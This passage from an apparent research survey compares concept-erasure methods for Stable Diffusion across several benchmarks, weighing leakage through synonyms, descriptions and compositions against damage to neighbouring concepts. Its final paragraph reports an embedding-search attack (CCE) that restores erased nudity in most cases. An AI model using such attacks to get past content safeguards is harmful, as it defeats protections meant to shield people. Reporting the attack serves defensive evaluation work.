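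Lu and colleagues tested the choice of steps by erasing 100 celebrities at once. With the full method, a face detector still recognized 4.3% of the erased faces and 84.6% of the faces of 100 other celebrities. When training covered all steps equally, the figures were 18.7% and 61.8%. Avoiding the early steps thus improved both erasure and preservation, although part of the gain may come from more efficient training. Lu and colleagues add that the gain is small for targets that share no words with other concepts.

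The evidence about traces in other words is weaker. The closed-form edit alone left 67.8% of the erased faces recognizable, and no experiment measured what it contributes to the erasure of synonyms. A prompt for a hound doesn't contain the word "dog", so removing the traces that "dog" leaves in other words helps only if "hound" leaves similar ones.

### Ten classes with three synonyms each

The main test used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. For each class and method, Lu and colleagues edited a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each copy then generated 200 pictures from "a photo of the" plus the name of the erased class, and 200 for each of three synonyms and each of the nine other classes. A CLIP model classified the pictures. The table gives the average percentage that it recognized as the class named in the prompt or, for synonyms, as the erased class.

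| Method | Target | Synonyms | Other classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 98.6 | 83.6 | 98.6 | – |
| Concept Ablation | 98.3 | 83.4 | 98.6 | 3.6 |
| SLD | 84.1 | 67.4 | 98.5 | 26.3 |
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 26.9 | 31.6 | 97.3 | 76.9 |
| ESD, other layers | 18.3 | 16.3 | 86.8 | 83.7 |
| UCE | 13.5 | 23.2 | 98.5 | 85.5 |
| MACE | 8.5 | 10.5 | 97.4 | 92.6 |

Concept Ablation is a fine-tuning method that teaches the model to treat the target as a chosen substitute. The harmonic mean combines the three accuracies, with $A_e$ for the erased class, $A_g$ for its synonyms and $A_s$ for the other classes:

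$$H = \frac{3}{(1-A_e)^{-1} + (1-A_g)^{-1} + A_s^{-1}} .$$

With "airplane" as the target, the version of ESD that tunes the layers outside cross-attention left 7.38% of airplanes and 5.92% of pictures from synonyms recognizable, and CLIP recognized 85.48% of the other classes. This gives

$$H = \frac{3}{1/0.9262 + 1/0.9408 + 1/0.8548} = 0.9057 .$$

MACE scored 9.06% on airplanes, 10.03% on their synonyms and 95.39% on the other classes, for a harmonic mean of 92.03%. That is about a point and a half above ESD, although ESD removed more of the airplanes and more of the synonyms. MACE's lead comes entirely from the other classes, where it lost 3.5 points and ESD lost 13.4. A developer who must keep a target out, whatever the damage to other classes, would prefer ESD here, but the combined score doesn't show this.

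The harmonic mean can also stay level while the balance between erasing and preserving shifts. In a further experiment on the 100 celebrities, Lu and colleagues trained only the value matrices and varied the number of training steps:

| Matrices trained | Steps | Erased faces recognized | Retained faces recognized | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| values | 1 | 15.39% | 82.37% | 83.48% |
| values | 5 | 12.72% | 80.45% | 83.73% |
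| values | 10 | 10.47% | 77.81% | 83.26% |
| values | 25 | 3.28% | 62.74% | 76.11% |
| values | 50 | 0.77% | 38.65% | 55.63% |
| keys and values | 50 | 4.31% | 84.56% | 89.78% |

When only the values were trained, going from one step to ten lowered recognition of erased and retained faces by almost five points each, and the harmonic mean barely changed. Going from 25 steps to 50 lowered recognition of erased faces by another 2.5 points, but lowered recognition of retained faces by 24. This steep tradeoff is specific to value-only training. Training both matrices, shown in the last row, preserved more faces than one step of value-only training and erased more than ten steps.

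These celebrity scores provide little evidence of how MACE affects people in general, because its protected concepts included the same 100 retained celebrities used in the test. The scores also don't measure generality. Lu and colleagues tested synonyms mainly for objects, since few celebrity names have precise equivalents.

### Synonyms that the unedited model misses

A low recognition rate on synonyms can come from the unedited model rather than the erasure. The three synonyms for "horse" were "equine", "steed" and "mount", and CLIP recognized a horse in only 45.7% of the pictures that the unedited model drew for them. After Concept Ablation was used to erase "horse", the rate was 45.3%, which counts as 54.7% generality. Yet the edit had removed almost nothing, since 99.7% of the pictures for "horse" itself still showed one. The problem is milder for ships, whose synonyms had a rate of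 64.2% before any edit. Some of the other listed synonyms, such as "vehicle" for automobile and "tadpole" for frog, are not synonyms.

Even when synonyms are carefully selected, an unedited model often fails to produce a recognizable picture of the right object. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) collected synonyms for the ten classes of Imagenette, a set of easily recognized object classes. They kept a synonym only if an image classifier put the right class among its five best guesses for more than half of the unedited model's pictures. The classifier's first guess was still right for only 58.5% of the synonym pictures, compared with 78.0% for the class names. A test that counted every wrong first guess as a successful erasure would therefore give the unedited model an erasure rate of 41.5% on these synonyms.

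Counting all five guesses raises the unedited model's score on synonyms to 92.5%, which makes it a better baseline. For "cassette deck", for example, the right class was never the first guess but was among the first five in 95% of pictures. But this method also counts neighboring concepts as correct. The synonyms for "English springer" include "Welsh springer spaniel", which is another breed.

Bui and colleagues erased five classes together and preserved the other five, in four combinations. In the table of their results on the five-guess count, the first two columns show how often the erased class was missing from the guesses, and the third shows how often synonyms of the preserved classes still produced those classes.

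| Method | Erased, by name | Erased, by synonym | Preserved, by synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 2.4% | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| UCE | 100.0% | 99.2% | 43.8% |
| MACE | 97.6% | 84.7% | 73.3% |
| ESD | 88.9% | 81.6% | 62.8% |
| Concept Ablation | 96.8% | 67.4% | 80.3% |
| AGE | 95.7% | 62.3% | 90.0% |

AGE, Bui and colleagues' own method, erased nearly as much as MACE when prompts used the class's name. When prompts used a synonym, more than a third of AGE's pictures still showed the erased class, which is part of the trade-off for its excellent preservation. Excluding ESD, the methods' ranking on erased synonyms is the exact reverse of their ranking on preserved ones, so erasure and preservation clearly conflict in this test. MACE beat ESD on both, so ESD's extra loss in preservation relative to MACE brought no gain in erasure.

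UCE's near-perfect erasure came from a badly damaged model. When Bui and colleagues used it to erase 25 classes at once, it scored 100% on erasure, but the classifier recognized the right class in only 0.1% of pictures of everything else.

Concept Ablation erased 96.8% here and almost nothing in Lu and colleagues' test. The two groups chose different targets and settings, so neither result shows how well the method works in general. The discrepancy is a reason to be wary of comparing methods across papers and of trusting a baseline that a rival has configured.

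The breadth of an erasure depends partly on the concept that replaces the target. Bui and colleagues tried seven replacements for each of five targets: a synonym, two close relatives, the general category, two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. Synonyms did the least damage to other concepts but were also the least effective at erasing the target. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Close relatives, such as a Clumber spaniel in place of an English springer, worked best. With every replacement, most of the damage was to concepts related to the target. The exceptions, "oboe" and "bell cote", were concepts that the unedited model already drew poorly. Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first, which a single similarity score for the pair cannot explain.

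### EraseBench

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) chose neighbors that erasure was likely to harm. Their benchmark, EraseBench, has more than 100 concepts and four types of relation. Some neighbors look like the target, as tigers look like cats. Others are artists with a similar style, such as Cézanne for Van Gogh, or members of the same category, such as guppies for goldfish. The last type is things people usually name together, such as a lock and a key.

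Each concept has at least ten prompts, from plain to elaborate, and each prompt yields ten pictures. Amara and colleagues tested five methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One, Receler, inserts small trainable layers after the cross-attention layers and trains them against prompts meant to bring the target back. A CLIP model again checked whether each picture matched its prompt. All values below are percentages. The first three columns are averages over ten objects, and the last gives the result for neighbors of 15 artists.

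| Method | Target | Paraphrases | Similar objects | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 69.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 61.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 27.4 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 22.8 |

MACE lost about one point of accuracy on CIFAR-10's other classes but almost 19 points on objects similar to the erased one. Its leakage was also much higher, at 37.7% for paraphrases compared with 10.5% for synonyms in Lu and colleagues' test. Most of the apparent balance between generality and specificity disappears when the neighboring concepts are close and the prompts are varied.

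The trade-off between generality and specificity varies across the table, however. ESD, MACE, AdvUnlearn and Receler all preserved similar objects about equally well, yet leakage under paraphrases ranged from 50.5% with ESD to 20.0% with Receler. With artists, MACE let through fewer paraphrases than Receler (36.7% versus 45.3%) and preserved more than twice as many neighboring styles. By harmonic mean, Receler led on objects, MACE on artists and members of the same category, and UCE on pairs such as lock and key, so a ranking based on one type of relation may not hold for another.

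The results for single targets are more informative than the averages. After Receler erased "cat", CLIP recognized only 2% of kittens, but also only 27% of tigers and 12% of lynxes. AdvUnlearn kept 99% of tigers and 74% of lynxes, but also 87% of kittens. CLIP recognized 100% of houses and hot-air balloons after each of the five erasures, so a test that used only unrelated concepts like these would not have detected Receler's damage to tigers and lynxes.

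When UCE erased "goat", it affected the neighboring concept "sheep" more than it affected two goat breeds, which is the problem that the similarity formula predicts. Recognition of "sheep" fell from 99% to 37%, while recognition of "Nubian goat" fell from 98% to 70% and of "Boer goat" from 94% to 71%.

Erasure also damaged some concepts that look nothing like the target. Before "lock" was erased, CLIP recognized 98% of keys. Afterwards it recognized 83% with UCE, 72% with AdvUnlearn, 59% with ESD, 50% with MACE and 30% with Receler. Keys and locks share contexts more than shapes, so testing only visually similar concepts would not reveal this loss.

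These figures include CLIP's labeling errors. CLIP labeled only 53% of the unedited model's pictures for "seal" as seals, and the share rose to between 67% and 74% after erasure with ESD, MACE or UCE. CLIP had probably given many of the original pictures a more specific label that was also in the benchmark, such as "harbor seal", since erasure is unlikely to have improved the model's seals. For "goat", the unedited score was 37%. An efficacy score that starts this low, or rises after erasure, is not evidence about whether erasure worked.

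EraseBench's paraphrases for "dog" are "puppy", "beagle" and "poodle", and those for "cat" include "tabby" and "British shorthair". A picture of a beagle therefore counts as leakage in EraseBench, but as successful preservation in Wang and colleagues' test. A fairer comparison would score subtypes separately from rewordings.

Classification accuracy understates collateral loss, because a neighboring concept can be recognizable and still badly drawn. Amara and colleagues used a model trained on human feedback to rate pictures for visible distortions, with higher scores for cleaner pictures. In the test with "cat" as the target, the score fell from 87.7 for the unedited model to 72.4 for UCE, 73.5 for MACE and 74.6 for AdvUnlearn. UCE had the best recognition scores for neighbors across the benchmark, but its pictures in this test were no cleaner than those of the other two. Eleven participants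 also compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that UCE should have spared, and they generally preferred the unedited model's pictures for quality and lack of distortion.

When Amara and colleagues erased cats and added tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the protected concepts one by one, pictures of these animals improved but remained worse than before the erasure, and cats gradually returned. Protecting a house, an elephant and a boat instead did not prevent the damage to similar animals. The evidence consists of sample pictures, so it doesn't measure how much of the erasure is lost as the similar animals improve. It does agree with the calculation for closed-form edits, in which protecting "cat" also shielded similar expressions for dogs.

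Widening the target had a more encouraging effect. Erasing a concept together with its paraphrases raised the average distortion score for similar objects from 71.9 to 78.3, whereas erasing it with unrelated concepts left it at 71.4. If that result holds up, a developer who wants to erase all cats should also name the breeds, which may even reduce distortion in images of similar animals such as tigers.

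### The CIFAR-10 test in 2026

Researchers still use the older protocol, in a reduced form. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, replaced the usual addition to a weight matrix with a rotation. Instead of $W + \Delta$, the edited model uses $PW$, where $P^{\top}P = I$. The simplest version of their method, OCE, solves

$$\min_{P^{\top}P = I} \|PWC_{\text{erase}} - WC_{\text{guide}}\|^2 + \|PWC_{\text{keep}} - WC_{\text{keep}}\|^2,$$

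where the columns of each $C$ are text embeddings. The problem has a closed-form solution. For several targets at once, OCE works with the space that their outputs span instead of matching each target to its own replacement. Sun and colleagues argue that the directions of a matrix's columns encode concepts, while the angles between them sustain the quality of all pictures, and a rotation preserves those angles. Their direct evidence for this is a small demonstration with the single concept "cat".

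A rotation preserves angles and lengths, so it leaves the distance between any two keys unchanged. This has a consequence that they don't discuss. Suppose the key for "dog" moves by a distance $D$ and the key for another word lies at a distance $\delta$ from it. By the triangle inequality, the other key must move by at least $D - 2\delta$. When $\delta$ is small compared with $D$, this family of edits is therefore guaranteed to move a synonym along with the target, but also any other neighbor that is equally close. The bound doesn't establish whether the neighbor's picture gets worse.

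On CIFAR-10, OCE left an average of 2.7% of images of the erased classes recognizable, compared with 8.5% for MACE. Accuracy on the other classes was 98.6%, within a tenth of a point of the unedited model's. OCE replaced most targets with a neighboring class, such as "dog" for "cat". On the first five classes, replacing targets with neighbors left 4.6% of target images recognizable, compared with 7.4% for an empty prompt, and preserved other classes slightly better. This agrees with Bui and colleagues' finding that closely related concepts work better as replacements.

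Sun and colleagues dropped the synonyms and took the harmonic mean of efficacy and specificity alone, so the test no longer measures generality. Their figures for the older methods match Lu and colleagues' to the second decimal, which makes the effect of the change easy to see. For "airplane", MACE's lead over ESD grows from 1.5 points to 4.2, though neither model changed. OCE's result does not show how well it erases "kitty" and "feline", if at all.

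The specificity score can barely distinguish good methods, because all the methods in Lu and colleagues' table except one version of ESD came within about a point and a half of the unedited model. Even UCE, which badly damaged sheep when it erased "goat", came that close. Averaging over nine classes also shrinks the effect of damage to any one class. If erasing "cat" destroyed every dog and harmed nothing else, the score would still be about 88%. MACE's loss of 3.5 points after erasing "airplane" could be a slight loss in every class or a loss of 32 points in one. OCE's losses are too small to conceal much damage of this kind, so dogs probably did survive when it erased "cat". But dogs and cats are about as similar as any two classes in CIFAR-10, and the sets of neighbors that Xue and colleagues compiled for CRCE are considerably harder.

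Sun and colleagues also erased up to 100 celebrities at once, which is a better test because faces are much more alike than ships and frogs:

| Method | Erased faces recognized | Retained faces recognized |
|---|---|---|
| unedited | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| UCE | 58.7% | 76.8% |
| MACE | 8.0% | 91.6% |
| SPEED | 5.2% | 92.7% |
| OCE | 3.4% | 94.4% |

SPEED is another recent closed-form method. The improvement since UCE is too large to be measurement error, and it appears on both measures. The order of the best methods is less certain, because OCE leads SPEED by less than two points on each measure, while MACE's retained score differs by seven points between this set-up and Lu and colleagues' version of the test, where MACE scored 4.3% and 84.6%. As with MACE, the edits protected the retained celebrities by name, so the scores show how well a method can spare the people on a list. Someone who is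 not on the list but resembles an erased celebrity may be preserved less well.

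## Comparisons on descriptions, subtypes and composed scenes

Besides using the target's name or a synonym, users can describe the target without naming it, ask for one kind of it, or mention it as one object among several. Four groups have tested erasures with such prompts, but only two also measured how well the same edited models generated neighboring concepts.

### Five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower

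In the earliest of these tests, from the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased descriptions of the Eiffel Tower and then prompted for the tower by name. They used the version of ESD that tunes the cross-attention layers, and erased five phrases, including "Parisian Iron Lady", "Famous Tower in Paris" and "A famous landmark of Paris". Before erasure, 79 of 100 pictures from prompts such as "People biking towards the Eiffel Tower" showed the tower. Erasing a description reduced this to 38 on average.

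Gandikota and colleagues take this as a sign that ESD responds to the meaning of a phrase and not only to its words. The figures support this, since only one of the five phrases contains the word "tower", and even if erasing that one removed every tower, the other four left an average of at most 47.5. ESD trains on pictures the model generates from the erased phrase. If "A famous landmark of Paris" mostly produces the Eiffel Tower, training steers the model away from the tower, which may be why erasing the description also affects prompts that name the tower.

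The same breadth could be a fault. "A famous landmark of Paris" also describes the Arc de Triomphe, but the test included only the Eiffel Tower, so we can't tell whether other landmarks disappeared too. If the target was every famous landmark in the city, the 38 towers that still appeared would count as leakage.

Developers more often erase a name and then worry about descriptions. Gandikota and colleagues report similar results in that direction but give no figures. Bui and colleagues found that erasing one concept can affect another more than the reverse, so results in one direction don't establish results in the other.

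### Subtypes and compositions in SEE

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called SEE (Side Effect Evaluation). It uses 79 objects from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and sorts them into 11 superclasses such as vehicle, animal and food. A prompt can give an object one of three sizes, one of three colors and one of three materials, or omit any of these, so there are $4^3 = 64$ prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in all.

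In SEE, everything below a concept in the hierarchy counts as part of that concept. Erasing "car" should remove red cars, and erasing "vehicle" should remove cars and buses. Wang and colleagues do the opposite, protecting labradors when "dog" is the target.

Saha and colleagues tested six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including SPM, which attaches small trained adapters to the model. Each edited model generated four images per prompt. CLIP and three models that answer questions about images were used to check what the images showed. The table gives CLIP's results in percent, and the other three models' results are within three points of them.

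| Method | Target and its compositions still drawn | Other objects still drawn | Target's attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |

Between a quarter and a third of the target pictures still showed the erased concept. Leakage increased as prompts differed more from the erased wording. After "bird" was erased, for example, sample pictures for "a red bird" still showed birds, although those for "a bird" did not.

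Results vary widely between objects, which the averages don't show. After erasure with RECE, 13% of pictures from fork prompts still contained a recognizable fork, while 73% of those from teddy bear prompts still contained a recognizable teddy bear. Part of this gap was there before erasure, because the unedited model drew a recognizable fork for only 37% of these prompts, compared with 97% for teddy bears. Relative to those rates, RECE left about a third of the forks and three quarters of the teddy bears. Teddy bears are therefore harder to erase than forks, which Saha and colleagues list among the easiest objects, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw scores.

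The first two columns come from the same edited models, so they can show a trade-off, and they do for UCE and RECE. RECE, which repeats UCE's edit, erased seven points more of the target than UCE but did nine points worse on other objects. The remaining four methods erased less of the target than RECE and did more damage to other objects.

Erasing one concept can also damage similar ones. When Saha and colleagues erased "cup" with UCE, RECE, MACE and SPM, recognition of cups fell from 92% to between 8% and 10%, and recognition of wine glasses fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%.

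Erasing a superclass had far less effect on its members. Saha and colleagues erased "vehicle" and then prompted for examples such as cars, buses and red cars. CLIP still labeled at least 91% of the pictures as vehicles after every method, compared with 96% before erasure. For seven of the eleven superclasses, the share stayed above 80% with all six methods. In the sample pictures for "food", the erased word no longer produced food, but "a large pizza" still produced a pizza.

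Some of these superclasses group objects by where they are found rather than by what they are. A fork is not a kind of "kitchen" and a teddy bear is not a kind of "indoor", so nobody would expect erasing either word to remove them. Oddly, the share fell furthest for these two superclasses, to around 60%. The failure is just as clear for real categories, since no method brought the share below 87% across vehicles, animals, food and furniture.

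In these tests, erasure spread more to neighboring concepts, from cups to wine glasses, than to subtypes, from vehicles to cars. This doesn't hold for every method, since STEREO destroyed nearly all dog breeds along with "dog" in Wang and colleagues' test. But an erasure that damages neighbors can still miss the target's own subtypes. The superclass test can't be used to study the trade-off because it records only whether the target survives.

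### Attributes that move to another object

SEE also includes prompts with two objects, such as "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant". If "couch" is the target, the edited model should draw an ordinary potted plant. If the plant turns blue instead, this is called attribute leakage. It is a form of collateral loss, unlike leakage of the target, and a test with one object per prompt can't detect it.

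The unedited model already gave the attribute to the wrong object in 35% of pictures. Erasure raised this rate by 17 percentage points with UCE and by 26 with SPM. Saha and colleagues traced the shift in the attention maps, which show where each word influences the picture. With "bench" erased, the influence of "wooden" moved from the bench to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

They report that size leaks most, and the final scores support this: after erasure, the other object had the target's size in 67% to 76% of pictures. But the unedited model already scored 55% on size, and it is unclear what a "large donut" looks like without something to compare it with. Color is better evidence because it is easier to judge and rose the most on average over the four methods with separate figures, from 20% to between 46% and 50%.

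SPM and ESD removed the fewest targets in this test and leaked the most attributes, which doesn't support Saha and colleagues' description of attribute leakage as a side effect of effective erasure. A simpler explanation is that the prompt still contains "blue" when the model can no longer attach it to a couch. The study didn't test how much of the leakage follows from that alone, which it could have done by prompting the unedited model with the noun deleted.

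### Erasing compositions one by one

Because erasing only an object's name left many of its compositions intact, Saha and colleagues also tried erasing the object together with all 63 of its compositions. Erasing them one after another removed more of the target than a single edit did. Sample pictures still showed couches and teddy bears after the single edit. After the successive edits, none showed a teddy bear, but those from RECE and MACE still contained objects that resembled couches.

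This could be a real gain in generality, because each edit can catch what earlier ones missed. It could also come from damage that builds up over dozens of edits. Huang and colleagues found that long sequences of edits can ruin a model, and a comparison that covers only the target wouldn't reveal such damage. Pictures of other objects from the same models would help distinguish the two explanations.

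### EraseEval

Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, set three criteria for their test, EraseEval. The edited model should still follow the rest of a prompt that names the target, should not generate the target from a related prompt that leaves out its name, and should still generate other concepts. They tested 11 methods on 18 targets, consisting of objects, artists' styles, copyrighted characters and logos, and celebrities.

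For most targets, the language model GPT-4o wrote a prompt that hints at the target without naming it. If the unedited generator didn't draw the target, GPT-4o tried again, up to five times. This avoids a weakness of many synonym tests, in which the generator often fails to draw the target even before it is edited.

The scores for the first two criteria are

$$M_1 = \lambda\,\cos(\text{caption}, \text{caption}'), \qquad M_2 = \lambda\,\cos(\text{picture}, \text{picture}').$$

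The prime marks the edited model, and the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are. $M_1$ uses prompts that name the target and compares GPT-4o's detailed captions of the pictures. $M_2$ uses the hints and compares the pictures themselves. The factor $\lambda$ sets the score to zero if two separate checks both find the target in the edited model's picture. For the third criterion, $M_3$ and $M_4$ measure whether pictures for 1,000 ordinary captions still match the text and look as realistic as before. The overall score is the geometric mean of all four.

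Styles leaked the most. With Van Gogh's style as the target, every method scored at least 0.93 when the prompt named him. When the prompt only hinted at him, seven of the eleven methods scored zero and two more scored below 0.02. Some objects showed the same pattern. For example, SPM scored 0.97 on prompts that named a cat and zero on prompts that only hinted at one.

SDD, a fine-tuning method, wrecked the model when erasing Van Gogh, with $M_3$ falling to 0.31 and $M_4$ to zero. Its $M_2$ of 0.58 is therefore only an apparent exception. Its $M_1$ was 0.94, about as high as that of the working models, so a high $M_1$ mainly shows that the target is absent and is little evidence that a picture follows the rest of the prompt. $M_2$ can mislead too, because 0.58 is also UCE's average for objects. Only $M_3$ and $M_4$ distinguish the two models, and because the overall score is a geometric mean,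 SDD's is zero.

All methods except SDD kept $M_3$ close to 1, and most kept $M_4$ close to 1 as well. Fuchi and Takagi conclude that the effect on other concepts is minimal. This holds for ordinary captions, but a test with such captions also missed the damage that Orgad and colleagues' edits did to neighboring concepts. EraseEval can therefore show leakage and the collapse of a whole model, but it can't show whether erasing cats has made the model worse at generating tigers.

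### Is "Starry Night" part of Van Gogh's style?

Fuchi and Takagi illustrate leakage with the prompt "A painting of starry night", which still produced a picture in Van Gogh's style after SPM had erased "Van Gogh style". They count this as a return of the target.

One objection is that *The Starry Night* is a single painting, not a style. Gandikota and colleagues erased the painting by training ESD on an image of it, and in their samples Van Gogh's style and other well-known artworks hardly changed, so a model can lose the painting and keep the style. A developer may also want the erasure tied to the artist's name, as it is when ESD tunes only the cross-attention layers. In that case, a prompt that doesn't name Van Gogh should work as before.

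The reverse, keeping the painting without the style, is hardly possible because a picture that people recognize as *The Starry Night* has to show Van Gogh's brushwork. The prompt also doesn't clearly refer to his painting, since artists can paint a starry night in many ways. An artist who wants protection from imitation would object to their style returning unrequested at least as much as to its appearing when users ask for it.

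The example should count as leakage if the target is a way of painting, and as preserved material if the target is only the link between a name and that way of painting. "Van Gogh style" suggests the first, so Fuchi and Takagi's reading seems reasonable. The picture can't show how much of the style survived. If swirling brushwork also returns for wheat fields and portraits, the model has kept the style. If it returns only with the words "starry night", the model has kept one famous painting, which a developer can erase separately.

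### EMMA

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) covers 206 targets: the same 79 COCO objects as SEE, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. It assesses erasure, retention of other concepts, computation required, picture quality and social bias. The latest version divides these five dimensions into 13 metrics, while the CVPR 2026 abstract gives the number as 12.

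Five of the metrics measure erasure. Their prompts refer to the target by its name, the name fused with another word ("cutecat"), a synonym or nickname, a short description, or a long one. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions. For objects, Wei and colleagues asked it to describe the target in one sentence without using its name or variants, and then to make the sentence more detailed. One result for "dog" begins "A loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail".

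The supplement to *EMMA* reports a test of whether people can identify the targets from the descriptions. Four native English speakers read 94 descriptions and, for each, chose between the target, two similar concepts and two random ones. They were right for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones. They made no mistakes on objects but were right only 80% of the time on styles. Picking from five options is easier than naming the target unaided, and the test doesn't show that an image generator would draw the target from its description.

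The unedited model's scores provide that information, and the descriptions work well for objects. The table gives, for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the percentage of pictures that showed the target or the other concept the prompt asked for.

| Method | Target, by name | Target, by synonym | Target, short description | Target, long description | Random objects | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
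| unedited | 94.3 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 83.5 | 59.4 | 74.3 | 78.8 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 38.3 | 87.8 | 74.6 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 26.2 | 93.4 | 86.0 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 | 91.6 | 79.4 |

ESD, UCE and MACE failed more often when prompts described the target than when they named it. MACE let through 1.4% of targets requested by name and 29.5% of those requested by long descriptions, even though the unedited model draws the object less often from a long description than from its name. ESD left half of the objects that the unedited model drew from long descriptions. Similarly, in the Eiffel Tower result, erasing a description left about half of the towers that prompts requested by name.

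Concept Ablation preserved other objects perfectly because it erased very little. Forget-Me-Not, which reduces the model's attention to the target, did worse. When Wei and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion 2.1, it erased none of the target objects but lowered recognition of random other objects from 93% to 75%.

ESD, UCE and MACE did more damage to objects similar to the target than to random ones. With "apple" erased, all three tended to draw orange-colored pictures without the features of the fruit when the prompt asked for an orange. UCE removed more described targets than ESD and MACE did and also preserved more similar objects, so covering more descriptions did not require more damage to similar objects. However, UCE fell short at removing targets when the prompt used their plain names. Its choice of replacement may be one reason. UCE turned "cat" into "animal", which a model may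 well draw as a cat, while MACE turned it into "sky". A close replacement may also have helped UCE preserve similar objects, as it did in Bui and colleagues' experiments.

Styles do show a conflict between generality and specificity:

| Method | Style, by name | Style, short description | Style, long description | Similar styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 67.8 | 18.6 | 10.9 | 68.7 |
| Concept Ablation | 13.6 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 27.7 |
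| MACE | 3.6 | 11.6 | 6.9 | 58.1 |
| UCE | 4.7 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 30.2 |
| ESD | 1.7 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 20.0 |

Leakage under descriptions fell from MACE to UCE to ESD, and so did the share of similar styles that survived. ESD leaked only five points less than MACE under short descriptions, but it preserved 38 points fewer of the similar styles. Concept Ablation leaked more than UCE and preserved slightly less, so some of the damage to similar styles was avoidable.

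These figures also explain why style descriptions seem easy to defend against in EMMA and hard in EraseEval. The unedited model produced a recognizable style from only 11% of EMMA's long descriptions, so a method could do nothing and still score 89% on erasure. Fuchi and Takagi, by contrast, mostly kept hints that had worked on the unedited model. The problem in EMMA is worse for celebrities. Descriptions produced the right face in only 4% to 8% of the unedited model's pictures, so high erasure scores there are nearly meaningless.

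Unsafe content was the hardest to erase. Long descriptions produced it in 39% of pictures before any edit and in 29% after ESD, the most effective method. ESD also lowered recognition of harmless related concepts such as "intimacy" from 63% to 48%, the largest loss on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Forget-Me-Not lowered it much further on version 2.1, from 73% to 24%.

EMMA's bias scores are meant to detect a different side effect, in which pictures of "a person" come to look more like men or white people. ESD slightly raised the score for gender in all five domains, from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014, but not the scores for ethnicity. Concept Ablation, UCE and MACE showed no consistent pattern. Forget-Me-Not lowered the scores for both gender and ethnicity in every domain, though it started from the more biased Stable Diffusion 2.1.

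Wei and colleagues checked the automatic judge by labeling the objects in a sample of pictures by hand and measuring the overlap with the judge's labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. The overlap was 0.97 for the unedited model but 0.65 to 0.70 for three edited ones. Part of the drop may come from the prompts, because the edited models' sample included descriptions and the unedited model's did not. For CLIP, which most other studies rely on, overlap with the hand labels fell from 0.97 to about 0.5. Small differences between methods are therefore not very reliable, in EMMA or elsewhere.

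### Which designs can show a trade-off

A study can show a trade-off only if it measures both leakage and collateral loss on the same edited model, and includes neighboring concepts close enough to the erased one to be at risk. Several of these tests measure only leakage or only collateral loss.

| Test | Leakage | Collateral loss | Both on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower test | by name, after erasing a description | not measured | no |
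| SEE, compositions | target with attributes | all other objects, near and far | yes |
| SEE, superclasses | subtypes | not measured | no |
| SEE, two objects | target in a composed scene | attributes on the other object | yes |
| SEE, one by one or all at once | target with attributes | not measured | no |
| EraseEval | hints | ordinary captions only | not for neighbors |
| EMMA | synonyms and descriptions | random and similar concepts | yes |

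Of the three methods that both SEE and EMMA tested on objects, UCE preserved other concepts best in both papers, followed by MACE and then ESD. ESD also had the most leakage, both in SEE's compositions and under EMMA's descriptions. Its greater damage to other concepts therefore reflects a weaker method rather than more thorough erasure, at least for ordinary objects.

The two benchmarks measured very different losses. After UCE's edits, recognition of other objects fell by 25 points in SEE, but in EMMA it fell by one point for random objects and less than nine for similar ones. Both used the same 79 objects and the same generator. Attributes may explain the gap, because 63 of SEE's 64 prompts per object contain at least one attribute, and sample pictures show that erasing "blue couch" can also remove blue chairs. The cause remains uncertain because Saha and colleagues' averages don't separate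 plain names from compositions.

Even the tests that measure both descriptions and neighbors compare finished methods, which differ in the layers they edit, the replacement they use and how strongly they erase. Neither group varied the strength of one method on a fixed target while measuring both. The comparison of UCE with RECE comes closest, because RECE extends UCE, and RECE's extra erasure did make the model worse at generating other objects.

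## What training against evasive prompts gains and costs

RECE repeats UCE's edit because a single edit leaves other text embeddings that still produce the target. Such embeddings are common. When Srivatsan erased nudity with ESD, only 3% of images from a set of suggestive prompts still showed it. But CCE, an attack that searches the embedding space directly and can find embeddings that match no word, brought nudity back in 86% of cases, compared with 95% for the unedited model.

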